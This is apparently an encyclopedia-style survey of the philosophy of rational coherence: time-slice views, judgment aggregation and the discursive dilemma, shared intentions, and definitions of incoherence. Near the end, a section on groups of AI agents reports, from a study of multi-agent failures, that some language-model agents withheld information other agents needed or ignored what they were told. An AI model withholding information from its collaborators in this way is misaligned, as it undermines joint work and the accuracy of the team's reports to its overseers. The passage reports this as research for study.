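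When he arrives, he remembers the mountains, but he would seem to remember them whichever way he had come. His credence in heads should therefore fall to 0.5, even though nobody has tampered with his memory. If travellers had to keep their earlier certainty, he would have to be sure of heads and one who came by sea would have to be sure of tails. Yet their present states of mind could be exactly alike, and neither could tell which certainty to keep.

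The example is strong evidence against a rule that people must always keep their earlier certainties, but weaker evidence that rationality never depends on anything a person has failed to notice. Worsnip describes someone who intends to tell a friend that the friend's partner is cheating, and knows she can do so only by calling today. She never considers the two together, perhaps because the call would be awkward, and so never intends to call. She is incoherent without being aware of it. Hedden could reply that she can discover this by reflecting, whereas the traveller can't recover his past that way.

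The main objection to time-slice rationality concerns unexplained changes of mind. Suppose Petra judges a painting to be a forgery on Monday, genuine on Tuesday, and a forgery again on Wednesday. Her evidence stays the same, and her attitudes cohere each day. Something seems wrong with her, but we can see it only by comparing her attitudes on different days.

Hedden answers that a body of evidence supports exactly one opinion. If so, Petra misjudges her evidence on at least one of the days, and we can criticize her for that day alone. If she remembers Monday's verdict on Tuesday, she may also be ignoring evidence that she still has. This answer is less convincing if the evidence permits more than one opinion. In that case, if Petra has forgotten her earlier verdicts, a time-slice theorist must accept that she is no more irrational than three historians who reach different verdicts.

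The answer does not extend to intentions, because a person like Sartre's student can have equally good options. A time-slice theorist can say that the student should foresee what he would lose by switching and consider it each time he decides. But if he forgets his previous decisions, he has no warning of that loss.

In *A Reply to the Synchronist* (2016), Abelard Podgorski defends diachronic requirements that govern processes. Such a requirement could forbid Petra to switch opinions without reconsidering her evidence, but allow her to change her mind if she does reconsider it. It need not forbid the traveller to lower his credence once he enters Shangri-La and can no longer rely on his memory of the mountains.

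## Consistent judgments and shared plans in groups, from 2002

People can disagree without being irrational, but courts, committees and companies have to turn their members' differing opinions into a single set of judgments. Those judgments can be inconsistent even when each member's opinions are consistent.

### Three judges and a contract

Suppose three judges have to decide whether a builder owes damages to a customer. By law, the builder is liable if and only if his contract with the customer was valid (*p*) and his actions violated its terms (*q*).

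| Judge | *p*: valid contract | *q*: contrary to its terms | *p* and *q*: liable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ames | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Boyd | Yes | No | No |
| Cole | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each judge reasons correctly. A majority accepts *p* and a majority accepts *q*, but only Ames accepts both, so most of the judges reject "*p* and *q*". If the court adopts the majority view on every question, it will hold that the contract was valid, that the builder breached it, and that he is not liable.

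*Unpacking the Court* (Kornhauser and Sager, 1986) began the study of how courts combine their judges' views. The two legal scholars named this problem the doctrinal paradox. The philosopher Philip Pettit called it the discursive dilemma, because it can arise in any group that reasons together about connected questions.

The U.S. Supreme Court split in this way in *Arizona v. Fulminante* (1991). A state court had convicted Oreste Fulminante of murder after hearing his confession to a fellow prisoner, a paid FBI informant who had offered to protect him from other inmates. The nine justices considered three questions, and a different group of five formed the majority on each:

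- Five found that the informant had coerced the confession.
- Five held that a conviction can stand despite a coerced confession if the confession was harmless, meaning that it made no difference to the outcome.
- Five found that this confession was not harmless.

Together, these answers meant Fulminante should have a new trial. But only four justices' own answers led to that result. Four others thought the confession was not coerced, and the ninth thought it was coerced but harmless. Anthony Kennedy, one of the four who thought it was not coerced, accepted the majority's answer to that question and cast the deciding vote for a new trial. If he had followed his own view, the conviction would have stood by five votes to four.

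### The impossibility theorem

The philosophers List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, asked whether some procedure other than majority voting would avoid the problem. They wanted the group's judgments to meet three conditions, which they assumed that each member's judgments already met:

- Completeness: for every proposition at issue, the group accepts either it or its negation.
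- Consistency: the group never accepts both a proposition and its negation.
- Deductive closure: the group accepts every proposition at issue that follows from others it accepts.

They also set three conditions for the procedure itself:

- Universal domain: it works for every possible combination of members' judgments.
- Anonymity: the result stays the same if members swap their sets of judgments, so nobody's opinion has special weight.
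- Systematicity: the group's judgment on a proposition depends only on which members accept that proposition, and depends on this in the same way for every proposition.

List and Pettit proved that no procedure meets all six conditions if the group has at least two members and the propositions include *p*, *q*, "*p* and *q*", and "not both *p* and *q*".

The three judges show why. Anonymity and systematicity require the court's judgment on a proposition to depend only on how many judges accept it. Two judges accept *p*, two accept *q*, and two accept "not both", so the court must accept all three or none. If it accepts all three, closure commits it to "*p* and *q*", which contradicts "not both". If it accepts none, completeness requires it to accept "*p* and *q*", because it did not accept the negation, "not both". Closure then requires it to accept *p*, which it did not accept either.

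This reasoning doesn't depend on majorities, so it also rules out requiring two-thirds support or unanimity. It extends to any larger odd number of judges if we add them in pairs, with one judge in each pair who agrees with Ames and one who rejects both *p* and *q*. With an even number, the judges can split equally between "*p* and *q*" and "not both", and the court must then accept both of these judgments or neither.

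Systematicity is the easiest condition to question. Lawyers treat the validity of a contract as a reason for holding someone liable, but systematicity prevents a court from treating reasons and conclusions differently. Relaxing anonymity alone helps very little. In *Logical Constraints on Judgement Aggregation*, Marc Pauly and Martin van Hees (2006) showed that this would allow only dictatorships, in which the group always adopts one particular member's judgments.

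### What each way out gives up

The court could vote on *p* and *q* and infer its verdict from the results. This premise-based procedure makes the builder liable. It gives up systematicity, because the judges' opinions on liability no longer count. The court can explain its verdict, even though most of its judges disagree with it.

A premise-based vote can commit a group to a conclusion that every member rejects. List and Pettit describe three employees who own their company and must decide whether to give up a pay rise to fund a safety measure. Each thinks the sacrifice is worthwhile only if the danger is serious, the measure is effective and the loss is bearable. Each rejects a different one of these claims, so all three oppose the sacrifice. But every claim has two supporters, so a premise-based vote would approve it.

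Members also have to agree on which propositions are the premises. Someone who is surer that the builder isn't liable than she is about the contract may prefer to reason from liability to the contract. And the procedure can reward dishonest votes. Boyd believes the contract was valid, but if he votes that it was not, the court will reach the verdict he thinks is right.

Under a conclusion-based procedure, the judges vote only on liability, and the builder wins. Mongin (2018), in *Judgment Aggregation*, observes that this respects the judges' final views, whereas voting on the issues gives the court a rationale. The court also gives up completeness, since it takes no position on *p* or *q*. It therefore can't tell the customer why he lost, or tell lower courts what to do in similar cases.

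In *The One and the Many*, Kornhauser and Sager (1993) propose that judges discuss matters such as whether the outcome or the rationale is more important, then hold a "metavote" on which procedure to use. The metavote works only if the judges set aside the result they want. Boyd and Cole both think the builder should win. If they choose the procedure for that reason, they will outvote Ames, and the metavote will repeat the vote on liability.

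A group could also defer to one member, which gives up anonymity. List and Pettit compare this to the authority of company directors, whom shareholders can overrule. The group could let that member decide only when the votes conflict. Deferring to a committee may not help, because the theorem applies to any committee of two or more.

The court could instead require more than a bare majority. If there are *k* propositions, counting each together with its negation as one, then a group's judgments are consistent if it accepts only what more than (*k* − 1)/*k* of its members accept. The court has three propositions, so it would need more than two-thirds of the three judges, which means all of them. The rule works because, for each proposition the group accepts, fewer than 1/*k* of the members reject it. The group accepts at most *k* propositions, so at least one member rejects none of them. That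 member's judgments are consistent, so the group's are too. However, the rule gives up completeness. The three judges would decide nothing, since they are not unanimous about any of the propositions.

Majority voting gives consistent judgments if an odd number of members, each with consistent judgments, can stand in a row so that, for every proposition, all those who accept it are on one side and all those who reject it are on the other. The person in the middle then belongs to every majority, so the group's judgments are the same as hers. Discussion may bring members closer to such a pattern. But a group that relies on it gives up universal domain, because majority voting can give inconsistent judgments when opinions don't line up this way.

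### Deciding one issue at a time

The court could also decide the questions in a fixed order, following the majority on each one unless its earlier decisions already implied an answer, in which case it would accept that answer. List (2002), in *A Model of Path-Dependence in Decisions over Multiple Propositions*, calls this rule priority to the past. Like premise-based voting, it gives up systematicity. It guarantees consistent judgments, but with the three judges' opinions, those judgments depend on the order of the questions.

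| Order of questions | First decision | Second decision | What the court must then hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract, terms, liability | The contract was valid | He acted contrary to it | He is liable |
| Contract, liability, terms | The contract was valid | He is not liable | He did not act contrary to it |
| Terms, liability, contract | He acted contrary to the terms | He is not liable | The contract was not valid |

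The rows match the complete opinions of Ames, Boyd and Cole. If the court starts with liability, it ends with Boyd's opinions or Cole's, depending on which question comes next. So whoever sets the agenda can make the court adopt any one judge's opinions without changing anyone's mind.

List proves that changing the order in which an agent considers propositions can reverse a verdict if and only if the judgments the agent would make on each proposition separately are jointly inconsistent. An individual can avoid the problem by making her opinions consistent. But a group that gives its members equal weight, allows them any consistent opinions and decides every question can't be sure of avoiding it.

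In List's example, based on one of Pettit's, three members of a government each support a different two of three spending increases, on education, health care and defence, so each increase has majority support. All three members oppose higher taxes, and all agree that the government can't afford every increase without raising them. If they vote on taxes first, they will reject a tax rise, approve the first two spending increases that come up and have to refuse the third. If they vote on taxes last, they will approve all three spending increases and then have to raise taxes.

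Keeping to earlier decisions makes sense if the questions were decided in order of importance, or if other people rely on those decisions. If the order is an accident of when the questions came up, the resulting judgments are accidental too. The government could reconsider one of the spending increases when it reached the vote on taxes, but it would need a way to choose which one, just as the AGM theory needs a ranking of beliefs.

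A court can treat like cases alike without solving this problem. Kornhauser and Sager found in 1986 that if each judge is consistent from case to case, the court will be too. For example, if every judge votes the same way in two identical cases, the majority will be the same in both. But they added that the coherence of a court's law also depends on whether its judges agree about what makes law coherent.

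### Shared intentions and joint goals

People in groups also have to fit their plans together. In *Shared Intention* (1993), Bratman explains what it is for two people to intend to do something together by extending his theory of individual planning. Suppose that you and I intend to paint a house together. On his account, three things are true:

- Each of us intends that *we* paint the house.
- Each of us intends that we do so because of both our intentions, and by means of subplans that mesh.
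- All of this is common knowledge, so each of us knows it, knows that the other knows it, and so on.

Subplans mesh if we could carry them all out together, even if they differ. If I care only about the colour and you care only about the cost, our subplans mesh because we can use any cheap paint of the right colour. If I plan to paint the whole house red and you plan to paint it all blue, our subplans don't mesh. We can still share the intention to paint it if each of us intends to settle on a colour we can both accept.

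Two people's intentions can be jointly satisfiable without being shared. Suppose one neighbour intends to clear the leaves from her half of a driveway, and the other intends to clear his. If both succeed, the whole driveway will be clear, but neither intended that. Conversely, two people can intend the same outcome but have plans that can't both succeed. In another of Bratman's examples, two gangsters each intend that they go to New York together, and each plans to get there by locking the other in the trunk of his car.

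David Velleman objected in *How to Share an Intention* (1997) that to intend something is to settle it, and I can't settle whether we will paint the house if you also have a say. Bratman answers that I can intend it if I can reasonably predict that you will agree. Margaret Gilbert thinks Bratman's account leaves out an obligation. If two people are walking together and one walks off without a word, the other has a right to complain. Bratman accepts that people who act together usually owe each other something, but he attributes this to the assurances they give each other. This seems right, since two people could sing a duet together even if they had agreed that either may stop at any time.

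Computer scientists needed a similar account for teams of programs and robots. Hector Levesque, Philip Cohen and José Nunes extended Cohen and Levesque's definition of a persistent goal in *On Acting Together* (1990). Suppose two robots are carrying a table to another room, and one of them sees that the door is locked. If each has only its own persistent goal, the robot that sees the door may drop the goal and let go of the table as soon as it believes that they can't succeed. Under a *joint* persistent goal, a robot that privately comes to believe this must adopt a further goal of making it mutually believed, so it must try to tell its partner.

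Mutual belief is hard to achieve. If messages can get lost, the first robot needs a reply to know that its partner received the warning, the partner needs to know that the reply arrived, and no number of messages can produce common knowledge. Practical systems have to rely on something weaker, such as a single acknowledgement.

Barbara Grosz and Sarit Kraus (1996), in *Collaborative Plans for Complex Group Action*, add that members must intend that their partners succeed in their parts of the task. If one cook is making a starter and another the main course, the first shouldn't use the only oven when that would ruin the main course, even if her own plan permits it.

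### Whether a group must be consistent to be an agent

People can share an intention without forming a further agent. List (2021), in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, says that workers on strike, or villagers who cooperate to provide a public good, remain separate agents acting together. He thinks companies and nation states are agents in their own right, because they have representations of how things are and of how they want things to be, and can act on both.

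List and Pettit argue that a group with a purpose has to keep its judgments consistent over time. They imagine a political party that announces in January that it will cut taxes, and in June that it will spend more on defence. In September it has to decide whether to cut other spending. If it decides against cuts and has already ruled out borrowing, nobody could carry out its programme, even if a large majority supported each part. Its members and the public also expect the party to answer for what it has announced. Christensen's married couple can have different credences in rain because each spouse speaks only for themselves, whereas the party makes all its announcements in its own name.

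But a group that keeps its judgments consistent can reach judgments that its members don't share, as when the employees commit themselves to a sacrifice that they all oppose. To work out the group's judgment on the sacrifice, we need the members' opinions on the other questions as well as on the sacrifice, and the procedure for combining them. List thinks this helps to show that a group's agency is not reducible to that of its members. He adds that social scientists can't explain what firms and states do without treating them as agents, and that this provisionally justifies thinking that they really are agents.

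A sceptic can reply that the judges' votes and the court's voting rule fully explain its verdict, so we don't need to add that the court believes anything. List could answer that we explain a person's actions by her beliefs even though her neurons would also explain them. But judges, unlike neurons, have beliefs of their own, so the sceptic can explain the court's verdict by its members' beliefs, whereas we can't explain a person's actions by the beliefs of her neurons. Spiegel (2026), in *The Intentional Synchronization of Individuals*, examines whether groups really exist by contrasting List and Pettit's theory with the psychologist Michael Tomasello's work on how individuals synchronize their intentions.

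Kornhauser and Sager (2004), in *The Many as One*, object to holding groups to the standards we apply to individuals. An ideal individual can have reasons and conclusions that fit together. But in cases like the builder's, a group can follow its members' votes on the reasons or their votes on the outcome, not both. Pettit favours following the votes on the reasons. Kornhauser and Sager reply that the comparison with individuals doesn't support this choice, since either option would make the group consistent.

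Kornhauser and Sager also argue that some groups don't need consistent reasons. Three friends are choosing between a bistro and a rib restaurant. Patricia and Lisa care about quality, but Patricia thinks the bistro has better food and Lisa thinks the rib place does. Jane agrees with Lisa about the food but wants to go to the bistro because it is closer. If the friends voted on reasons, they would choose quality as their standard, judge the rib place better and go there. But two of the three want to go to the bistro, and it would be strange to overrule them. Kornhauser and Sager think a group that is combining preferences should usually vote on outcomes. The case for consistent reasons is stronger when a group has to justify its decision to someone else, as a court does.

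Full consistency also seems too strict a condition for agency. The author who admits in her preface that her book contains errors has inconsistent beliefs and is still an agent. A committee that publishes a long report with a similar preface could also be an agent. List and Pettit's argument works better as a claim about the judgments a group has to act on together, such as the party's decisions on taxes and spending.

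### Groups of AI agents

List suggests that group agents are a special case of artificial intelligence, one that runs on social rather than electronic hardware. Companies and AI systems both combine information from several sources and revise their beliefs in response to their environment. To function well, each has to meet certain rationality conditions as a whole. But List also notes that members' attitudes determine a group's attitudes, whereas designers and operators only causally influence an AI system's attitudes.

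List and Pettit's theorem applies to software as well as to people. Suppose three language-model agents review a change to a program, and each recommends releasing it if and only if it fixes the fault and is secure. If one concludes that the change meets both conditions, another that it meets only the first, and the third that it meets only the second, their votes will have the same pattern as the judges'. A designer who takes a majority vote on each question will get a report that the change fixes the fault, is secure and should not be released. She could prevent this with a premise-based procedure, but she would then release a change that two of the three reviewers oppose. She could also use three copies of a model that always agree, but the second and third votes would then add no information.

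Agents that divide up a task also have to coordinate their plans. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025), Mert Cemri, Melissa Pan and colleagues studied records of language-model agents working together and sorted their failures into 14 kinds. Some agents withheld information that others needed, or ignored what others had told them. An agent with a joint persistent goal would have to share information showing that the team had already succeeded or could not succeed. The classification covers failures at tasks, so it does not measure how often such groups reach inconsistent judgments. To measure that, researchers would have to record each agent's answers to a set of connected questions and compare them with the group's answers.

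## Coherence as possible joint satisfaction, 2018 to 2023

Philosophers had defended the probability axioms by arguing that violating them exposes a person to sure loss, and had defended the demands on intentions by appeal to the needs of planning, with no obvious connection between the two defenses. Sure loss could not serve as a general explanation because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, it isn't obvious that anyone can exploit a person merely because she doesn't intend to do what she thinks she ought to do. Broome wrote in 2013 that he had no general method for identifying requirements of rationality and had to rely largely on intuition.

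Worsnip replied in 2018 that philosophers who test proposed requirements one by one need some idea of what they are testing for.

### Attitudes that do not survive full awareness

Worsnip proposed that a set of attitudes is incoherent if and only if it is part of the nature of those attitudes that anyone who has them all is disposed to give up at least one under conditions of full transparency. Conditions are fully transparent when the person knows and consciously believes that she has the attitudes, without self-deception or a divided mind, even if she doesn't notice that they clash. The set can include the lack of an attitude, such as the lack of an intention, which a person "gives up" by forming the intention.

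The person in the earlier example intends to tell a friend about her partner's cheating but avoids thinking about the phone call. Suppose she instead announced that she intended to tell her friend, that she could do so only by calling today, and that she had no intention of calling. Worsnip thinks we would take this as a joke. She might wish to tell her friend, but she would not intend to, because an intention, unlike a wish, tends not to persist under that kind of reflection.

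The disposition has to come from the attitudes themselves. In *What (in)coherence is not*, Fink imagines someone who intends to eat sugar and also intends to eat butter. When he notices that he has both intentions, he tends to drop one because he fears becoming obese. This tendency comes from his fear rather than from the intentions, so the two intentions are not incoherent.

Worsnip also argues that we rely on people's coherence to work out what they think. If Tim intends to drink a beer and walks to the fridge, we conclude that he believes there is beer in it. We would have no grounds for this if he were just as likely to walk to the fridge while believing that the only beer was in the garage. But we need not assume that his belief is reasonable, since he may have forgotten that he drank the last bottle.

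Dialetheists hold that some contradictions are true. A dialetheist might report, with full awareness, that she believes both a claim and its negation. Worsnip answers that people can be wrong about what they believe, and that anyone who thinks the dialetheist does have both beliefs will probably deny that they are incoherent. The second part of this answer is doubtful, because a critic could easily think that she has both beliefs and that having them makes her incoherent.

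### The charge of circularity

Fullhart and Martinez agree that Worsnip has found a useful sign of incoherence but deny that he has explained what incoherence is. When a woman notices that she has contradictory beliefs, she sees that she has to change something and reasons about what to change, rather than simply losing one of the beliefs. The natural explanation is that she has noticed the incoherence. If so, Worsnip explains incoherence by a disposition that we can understand only by appeal to incoherence.

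Worsnip had already answered a related charge by saying that we can describe the disposition without mentioning coherence. His definition therefore isn't circular, but the explanation might still be. Similarly, we can describe a smoke alarm's tendency to sound without mentioning smoke, but we need smoke to explain why it sounds. In his 2021 book, Worsnip makes the weaker claim that all and only incoherent sets of attitudes share this disposition, which can serve as a test for incoherence. This claim avoids the charge but doesn't explain what makes the attitudes incoherent.

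### Fink's dilemma

Suppose a woman intends to fix her car and has no belief about whether she intends to. To meet Worsnip's condition of full transparency, she would have to believe that she has the intention, and then she would no longer lack that belief. So nobody can hold this combination under full transparency, and Fink concludes that Worsnip's account cannot assess the combination.

This matters because some such combinations look irrational. Suppose someone believes that it is raining, and also believes that if she believes this, then she believes that she believes it. But she lacks the belief that she believes it is raining. She seems to have missed a simple inference, and Worsnip's test again gives no result.

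Fink considers two repairs, and argues that both make matters worse:

- Worsnip could stipulate that a combination is coherent if nobody can be fully aware of having it. The missed inference about rain would then be coherent. Fink also doubts that anyone can be fully aware of believing both a claim and its negation, so contradictory beliefs might turn out coherent too.
- He could use a weaker kind of awareness that does not involve belief. The woman could then be aware both that she intends to fix her car and that she does not believe she intends to. She would find this hard to sustain, so she would count as incoherent. So would anyone who had an attitude without believing that they had it. Forming the belief would not help, because they would then need a belief about *that* belief, and so on without end.

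Worsnip could perhaps reply that awareness replaces the woman's missing belief, and that no clash makes her give anything up. She would then not count as incoherent, but we still would not know how to assess the case about rain. The dilemma is therefore a bigger problem for the account as a complete definition than for the test in ordinary cases, such as the unmade phone call.

### What beliefs and intentions are for

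Brunero (2020), in *Instrumental Rationality*, started from the roles attitudes play in a person's mind. The aim of a belief is to represent things correctly, and the aim of an intention is to control action effectively. As Lee (2025) explains in *Brunero’s Non-Normative Disjunctivism and Means-Ends Reasoning*, the idea is that an attitude's aim is part of what makes it the kind of attitude it is, just as the function of filtering toxins is part of what makes something a liver.

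Suppose a man intends to visit Venice, believes he must buy a ticket to get there, and does not intend to buy one. If he goes on like this, either his belief is false or he will not get to Venice. So at least one of his attitudes is bound to fail in its aim, and Brunero takes this to explain why the man is irrational.

Brunero denies that this failure is a failure to respond to reasons. Lee objects that calling the man irrational is a criticism, and that the man is entitled to ask what justifies it. Lee thinks we can answer that the man has broken a valid rule of practical reasoning. But this objection concerns why people should be coherent, so Brunero could still be right about what the man's incoherence consists in.

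Missing beliefs are a greater difficulty. Suppose Ines believes that today is a public holiday and that if today is a public holiday, the library is closed, but she has no belief about whether the library is closed. Both her beliefs can achieve their aim of being true even if she never draws the conclusion. Brunero wanted to count her as incoherent, so he suggested that the aim of truth belongs to the mechanisms that form beliefs. Fullhart and Martinez reply that logic doesn't stop Ines's mechanism from achieving its aim, since the mechanism only has to form the missing belief. Even the mechanism of someone with contradictory beliefs can achieve its aim by dropping one of them.

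Brunero could require the mechanisms to achieve their aims without any further change in the person's attitudes. Fullhart and Martinez think this would give the right result in many cases but would make the mechanisms unnecessary, since we can just ask whether the attitudes could all succeed while the person's mind stays as it is.

### The definition and how it works

Fullhart and Martinez build their own account on this idea. They define a psychological profile as a partial description of an agent's mental states at a given time, which may include attitudes that she lacks. A profile is coherent if and only if both of the following clauses hold in at least one logically possible world, and their holding there is what makes it coherent:

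1. All the states that the profile lists are satisfied.
2. The profile still describes the agent's mind correctly.

Someone who believes both that a museum is open and that it is not open fails the first clause, because no possible world makes both beliefs true.

Suppose a woman intends to have lunch in London on Friday, intends to spend that day in Leeds, and believes that she will not do both. Any two of these states could be satisfied together, but if she carries out both intentions, her belief is false. No world satisfies all three, so she fails the first clause too.

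Means-end incoherence involves the second clause. For example, a person may intend to officiate at a wedding, believe that she will not do so unless she now intends to get ordained, and lack that intention. There are worlds in which she officiates and her belief is true, but in all of them she now intends to get ordained, so her profile does not describe her there. Without the second clause, she would count as coherent, because a missing intention has no satisfaction condition of its own.

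The same reasoning shows why she may put off the decision if she thinks next month will be early enough. Her profile covers only the present, so it is still correct in some worlds where she forms the intention next month and then officiates.

The definition would also explain the disposition that Worsnip described. Fullhart and Martinez think that having an attitude involves some commitment to its being satisfied. A person who sees that her attitudes can't all be satisfied while her mind stays as it is will therefore tend to change her mind.

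### Ignored consequences and cyclic preferences

Ines's attitudes are coherent on this definition, because in some worlds today is a holiday, the library is closed, and she still has no view about the library. Harman had to appeal to a principle against cluttering the mind to explain why people need not believe everything that follows from their beliefs. Fullhart and Martinez do not need this principle, because the attitudes of a person who merely fails to notice a consequence can all be satisfied together.

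The result changes if Ines cares whether the library is closed. Fullhart and Martinez interpret caring as wanting to believe the library is closed if and only if it is. In every world where her two beliefs are true, the library is closed, so her desire is satisfied only if she believes it is closed. Her profile includes her lack of this belief, so the profile is incoherent. They conclude that the requirement to draw such inferences is partly practical, because it applies only to people who want an answer.

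This treatment of caring has the awkward consequence that someone can be incoherent just because she is curious and undecided. Suppose a juror has no view yet about whether the defendant is guilty. She wants to believe that he is guilty if and only if he is, and to believe that he is not guilty if and only if he is not. He is either guilty or not, so she can satisfy both desires only by having a belief she now lacks, which makes her incoherent by the definition. Fullhart and Martinez could say that she wants to have the right belief by the end of the trial. But if Ines also wants only to have the right belief later, she can coherently ignore the conclusion for now.

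Their account of cyclic preferences depends on the idea that preferring one thing to another involves judging it better. The philosopher described earlier prefers writing to volunteering, volunteering to television, and television to writing. If no two of these options are equally good, there are six ways to rank them, and each makes at least one of his judgements false. If writing is best and television worst, for example, he is wrong to judge television better than writing. If any two options are equally good, he is wrong about that pair. His preferences therefore can't all be satisfied, and part of what is wrong with them lies in his beliefs.

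But the three judgements do not contradict one another by form alone. If we replace "is better than" with "beat", they could all be true of three football teams, each of which has beaten one of the others. Fullhart and Martinez therefore need to assume that betterness cannot run in a circle in any logically possible world. Most philosophers accept this, though Larry Temkin has questioned it.

### Akrasia

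Suppose a man believes that he ought, all things considered, to apologise for his rudeness, but does not intend to. This is akrasia, which the enkratic requirement forbids. But his belief could be true while he still lacks the intention, so his profile satisfies both clauses.

Fullhart and Martinez are willing to conclude that akrasia isn't incoherent. We can't make sense of what someone is trying to do if he intends both to apologise and not to apologise, but we can understand someone who thinks he ought to apologise and won't. They add that philosophers disagree about what an all-things-considered judgement is, and that the rival accounts have trouble with akrasia too. They also suggest that, if Lord's guarantee view is right, philosophers might have mistaken akrasia for incoherence because an akratic person always fails to respond to some reason, which makes one of his states faulty in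 some way other than incoherence.

The comparison with contradictory intentions is the best of these arguments. The failure of rival accounts is weaker evidence, since it might show only that all the accounts so far are incomplete. Worsnip takes a middle position, on which incoherence comes in degrees and akrasia is a mild form of it. He thinks that anyone who judges that he ought to do something has some disposition to intend to do it, but that other things can block this disposition.

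Fullhart and Martinez could instead accept a theory on which believing that one ought to do something always involves intending to do it. A man who believed he ought to apologise but intended *not* to would then have two contradictory intentions. Worsnip considers a similar view and rejects it as too strong, because people do seem to be knowingly akratic.

The accounts differ more clearly on Kolodny's example of a father who believes that his son is innocent and also that the evidence does not support this. Worsnip thinks that people can sustain such beliefs only by not dwelling on them. His example is Fabian, who admits on reflection that he has poor evidence for thinking himself attractive to women, then drives off in his sports car with the music turned up until he stops thinking about it. But the father's two beliefs can both be true, because the son may be innocent even though the evidence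 doesn't support it. The beliefs are therefore coherent if a belief only has to be true to be satisfied.

Fullhart and Martinez allow for a stricter condition, on which a belief is satisfied only if it amounts to knowledge. Knowledge is usually thought to require support from evidence. If it does, the father could not know both things, and his beliefs would be incoherent under this condition. Whether his beliefs are coherent under the definition therefore depends on what it takes to satisfy a belief.

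### Conflicting desires

The definition may also be too strict. A party guest who wants to stay and wants to leave cannot get everything she wants, but nobody thinks she is irrational.

Fullhart and Martinez suggest that she wants to stay because she wants to have fun, and wants to leave because she wants to be rested. We can then describe her as having these two more general desires, together with beliefs about what would promote them. Her profile is coherent because in some possible worlds she has fun another way and is well rested, and her beliefs are true.

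They accept that conflicting desires are incoherent if a person does not have them for the sake of anything else. Their example is someone who desires sleep more than fun and also fun more than sleep. This example is too easy because the two desires rank the same things in opposite ways. They also accept, in a footnote, that it is incoherent to want something for its own sake while believing that it won't happen. By the same reasoning, Williams's father, who is only grieving, would be incoherent if he wanted for its own sake that his son had survived the shipwreck while believing that he had not.

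Fullhart and Martinez offer another reply, on which a desire is satisfied if its object is desirable. It can be desirable in one respect for the guest to stay and in another for her to leave, and the son's survival can be desirable even though he died. This reply handles both cases much better, but it undermines what they say about Ines. Her desire for a true belief about the library would be satisfied as long as such a belief was desirable, which it could be in a world where she didn't have it. Her profile would then be coherent even if she cared about the answer. To keep both results, they would have to treat caring as something other than an ordinary desire, perhaps as an intention.

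### Suspended judgement and credences

A person suspends judgement about a question if she has considered it and takes neither side. This differs from never having thought about it, and it seems incoherent to suspend judgement about something while also believing it. Fullhart and Martinez describe three views of what suspending judgement is:

- It may consist partly in having no belief either way. Nobody could then believe something and suspend judgement about it, so there would be no incoherence to explain.
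- It may involve an *intention* to have no belief either way. A person who has a belief on the matter can satisfy this intention only by losing the belief, and then her profile no longer describes her.
- It may involve a *belief* that one has no belief either way. If she does have a belief on the matter, this further belief is true only in worlds where her profile is wrong about her.

In their example, someone believes that anyone who loves *The Big Bang Theory* has bad taste and that his brother Paul loves it, but suspends judgement about whether Paul has bad taste. Neither belief alone answers the question, so the intention to stay neutral can explain his incoherence only if it rules out groups of beliefs that together imply an answer, as well as single beliefs that do.

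The definition is harder to apply to credences, because a credence of 0.7 in rain is neither true nor false. If it were a belief that the probability of rain is 0.7, the definition would apply directly. Ana's credences of 0.7 in rain and 0.4 in no rain would then be incoherent, because the probabilities of rain and no rain don't add up to 1.1 in any world. But many philosophers reject this view of credences, partly because it doesn't easily account for conditional credences.

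Fullhart and Martinez therefore offer a relative version of their account, based on accuracy. A set of credences *c* is jointly satisfiable relative to another set *c*′ if there is a logically possible world where *c* is at least as accurate overall as *c*′. *c* is incoherent if and only if there is some *c*′ relative to which it is not jointly satisfiable. Ana's credences are incoherent because credences of 0.65 and 0.35 are more accurate overall whether or not it rains.

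They also consider the view that a credence is satisfied if it matches the probability of the claim on the person's evidence. These probabilities obey the axioms, so Ana's credences could not both match them. One might object that her evidence could permit any credence from 0.6 to 0.7 in rain and any from 0.3 to 0.4 in no rain, making each of her credences justified. They answer that justified credences may differ from the probabilities on a person's evidence.

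### The author of the preface

Fullhart and Martinez's definition applies to Makinson's author, though they do not discuss her. She believes every claim in her book and believes that at least one is false. There is no world where all of these beliefs are true, so a profile that lists them all is incoherent. Goldstein's tourist, who intends to visit each of 20 cathedrals and to skip at least one, is incoherent for the same reason.

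This is unwelcome if, as many philosophers think, the author is rational. A defender of the definition could say that the author's evidence supports beliefs that do not cohere, so she has good reason to be incoherent. Worsnip, by contrast, argues that her beliefs are not even structurally irrational.

The relative version offers another solution. Fullhart and Martinez suggest extending it to all attitudes, so that a set is incoherent if it is not jointly satisfiable relative to some relevant alternative. We could apply this to outright beliefs by using Easwaran's scoring of true and false beliefs. The author is then coherent if each of her beliefs, including the one in her preface, is probable enough, while the cook is still incoherent.

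But if a set of beliefs succeeds only when all of them are true, the author is incoherent again. So the relative version does not resolve the old dispute about whether beliefs should be true one by one or usable together.

### Why the account does not extend across time

A profile describes an agent at a single time, so the definition covers only synchronic coherence. It counts even a brief conflict as incoherence. Suppose a woman intends to buy bread on Sunday and then reads a sign saying that the bakery is closed on Sundays. If she believes the sign before she drops her plan, she is incoherent until she drops it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the view that people are not open to criticism for taking a little time to adjust, and notes that it is hard to say how much time is reasonable.

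The account can't be extended to coherence across time by including attitudes from different times in one profile and requiring that they could all be satisfied together. This follows from the definition, although Fullhart and Martinez do not discuss it. If a woman believes on Monday that a bakery opens on Sundays, then reads its sign and believes on Tuesday that it does not, no world makes both beliefs true. Correcting her error would therefore make her incoherent, and the same would hold for every correction of an error.

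On Tuesday she can no longer change what she believed on Monday, so to comply with the extended requirement she would have to refuse to believe the sign. She could keep her false belief or take no view about the bakery, but she could not correct her mistake.

The relative version has the same problem. Suppose a man has a credence of 0.5 on Monday that a coin landed heads, and raises it to 0.9 on Tuesday after a fairly reliable witness tells him it did. His squared errors for the two days add up to 0.26 if the coin landed heads and 1.06 if it landed tails. With a credence of 0.7 on both days, the totals would have been 0.18 and 0.98. That alternative is more accurate in both cases, so he would be incoherent because he had learned something. The comparison is unfair, since he had no reason on Monday to have a credence of 0.7.

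We could leave out attitudes the person has since given up, but that would leave only her present profile. Or we could leave out only those she gave up for a good reason. This would allow for learning, but her coherence would then depend on her evidence, which is a matter of substantive rationality. We could also look at how she *plans* to respond to evidence, as in Bea's case, but she has those plans at one time.

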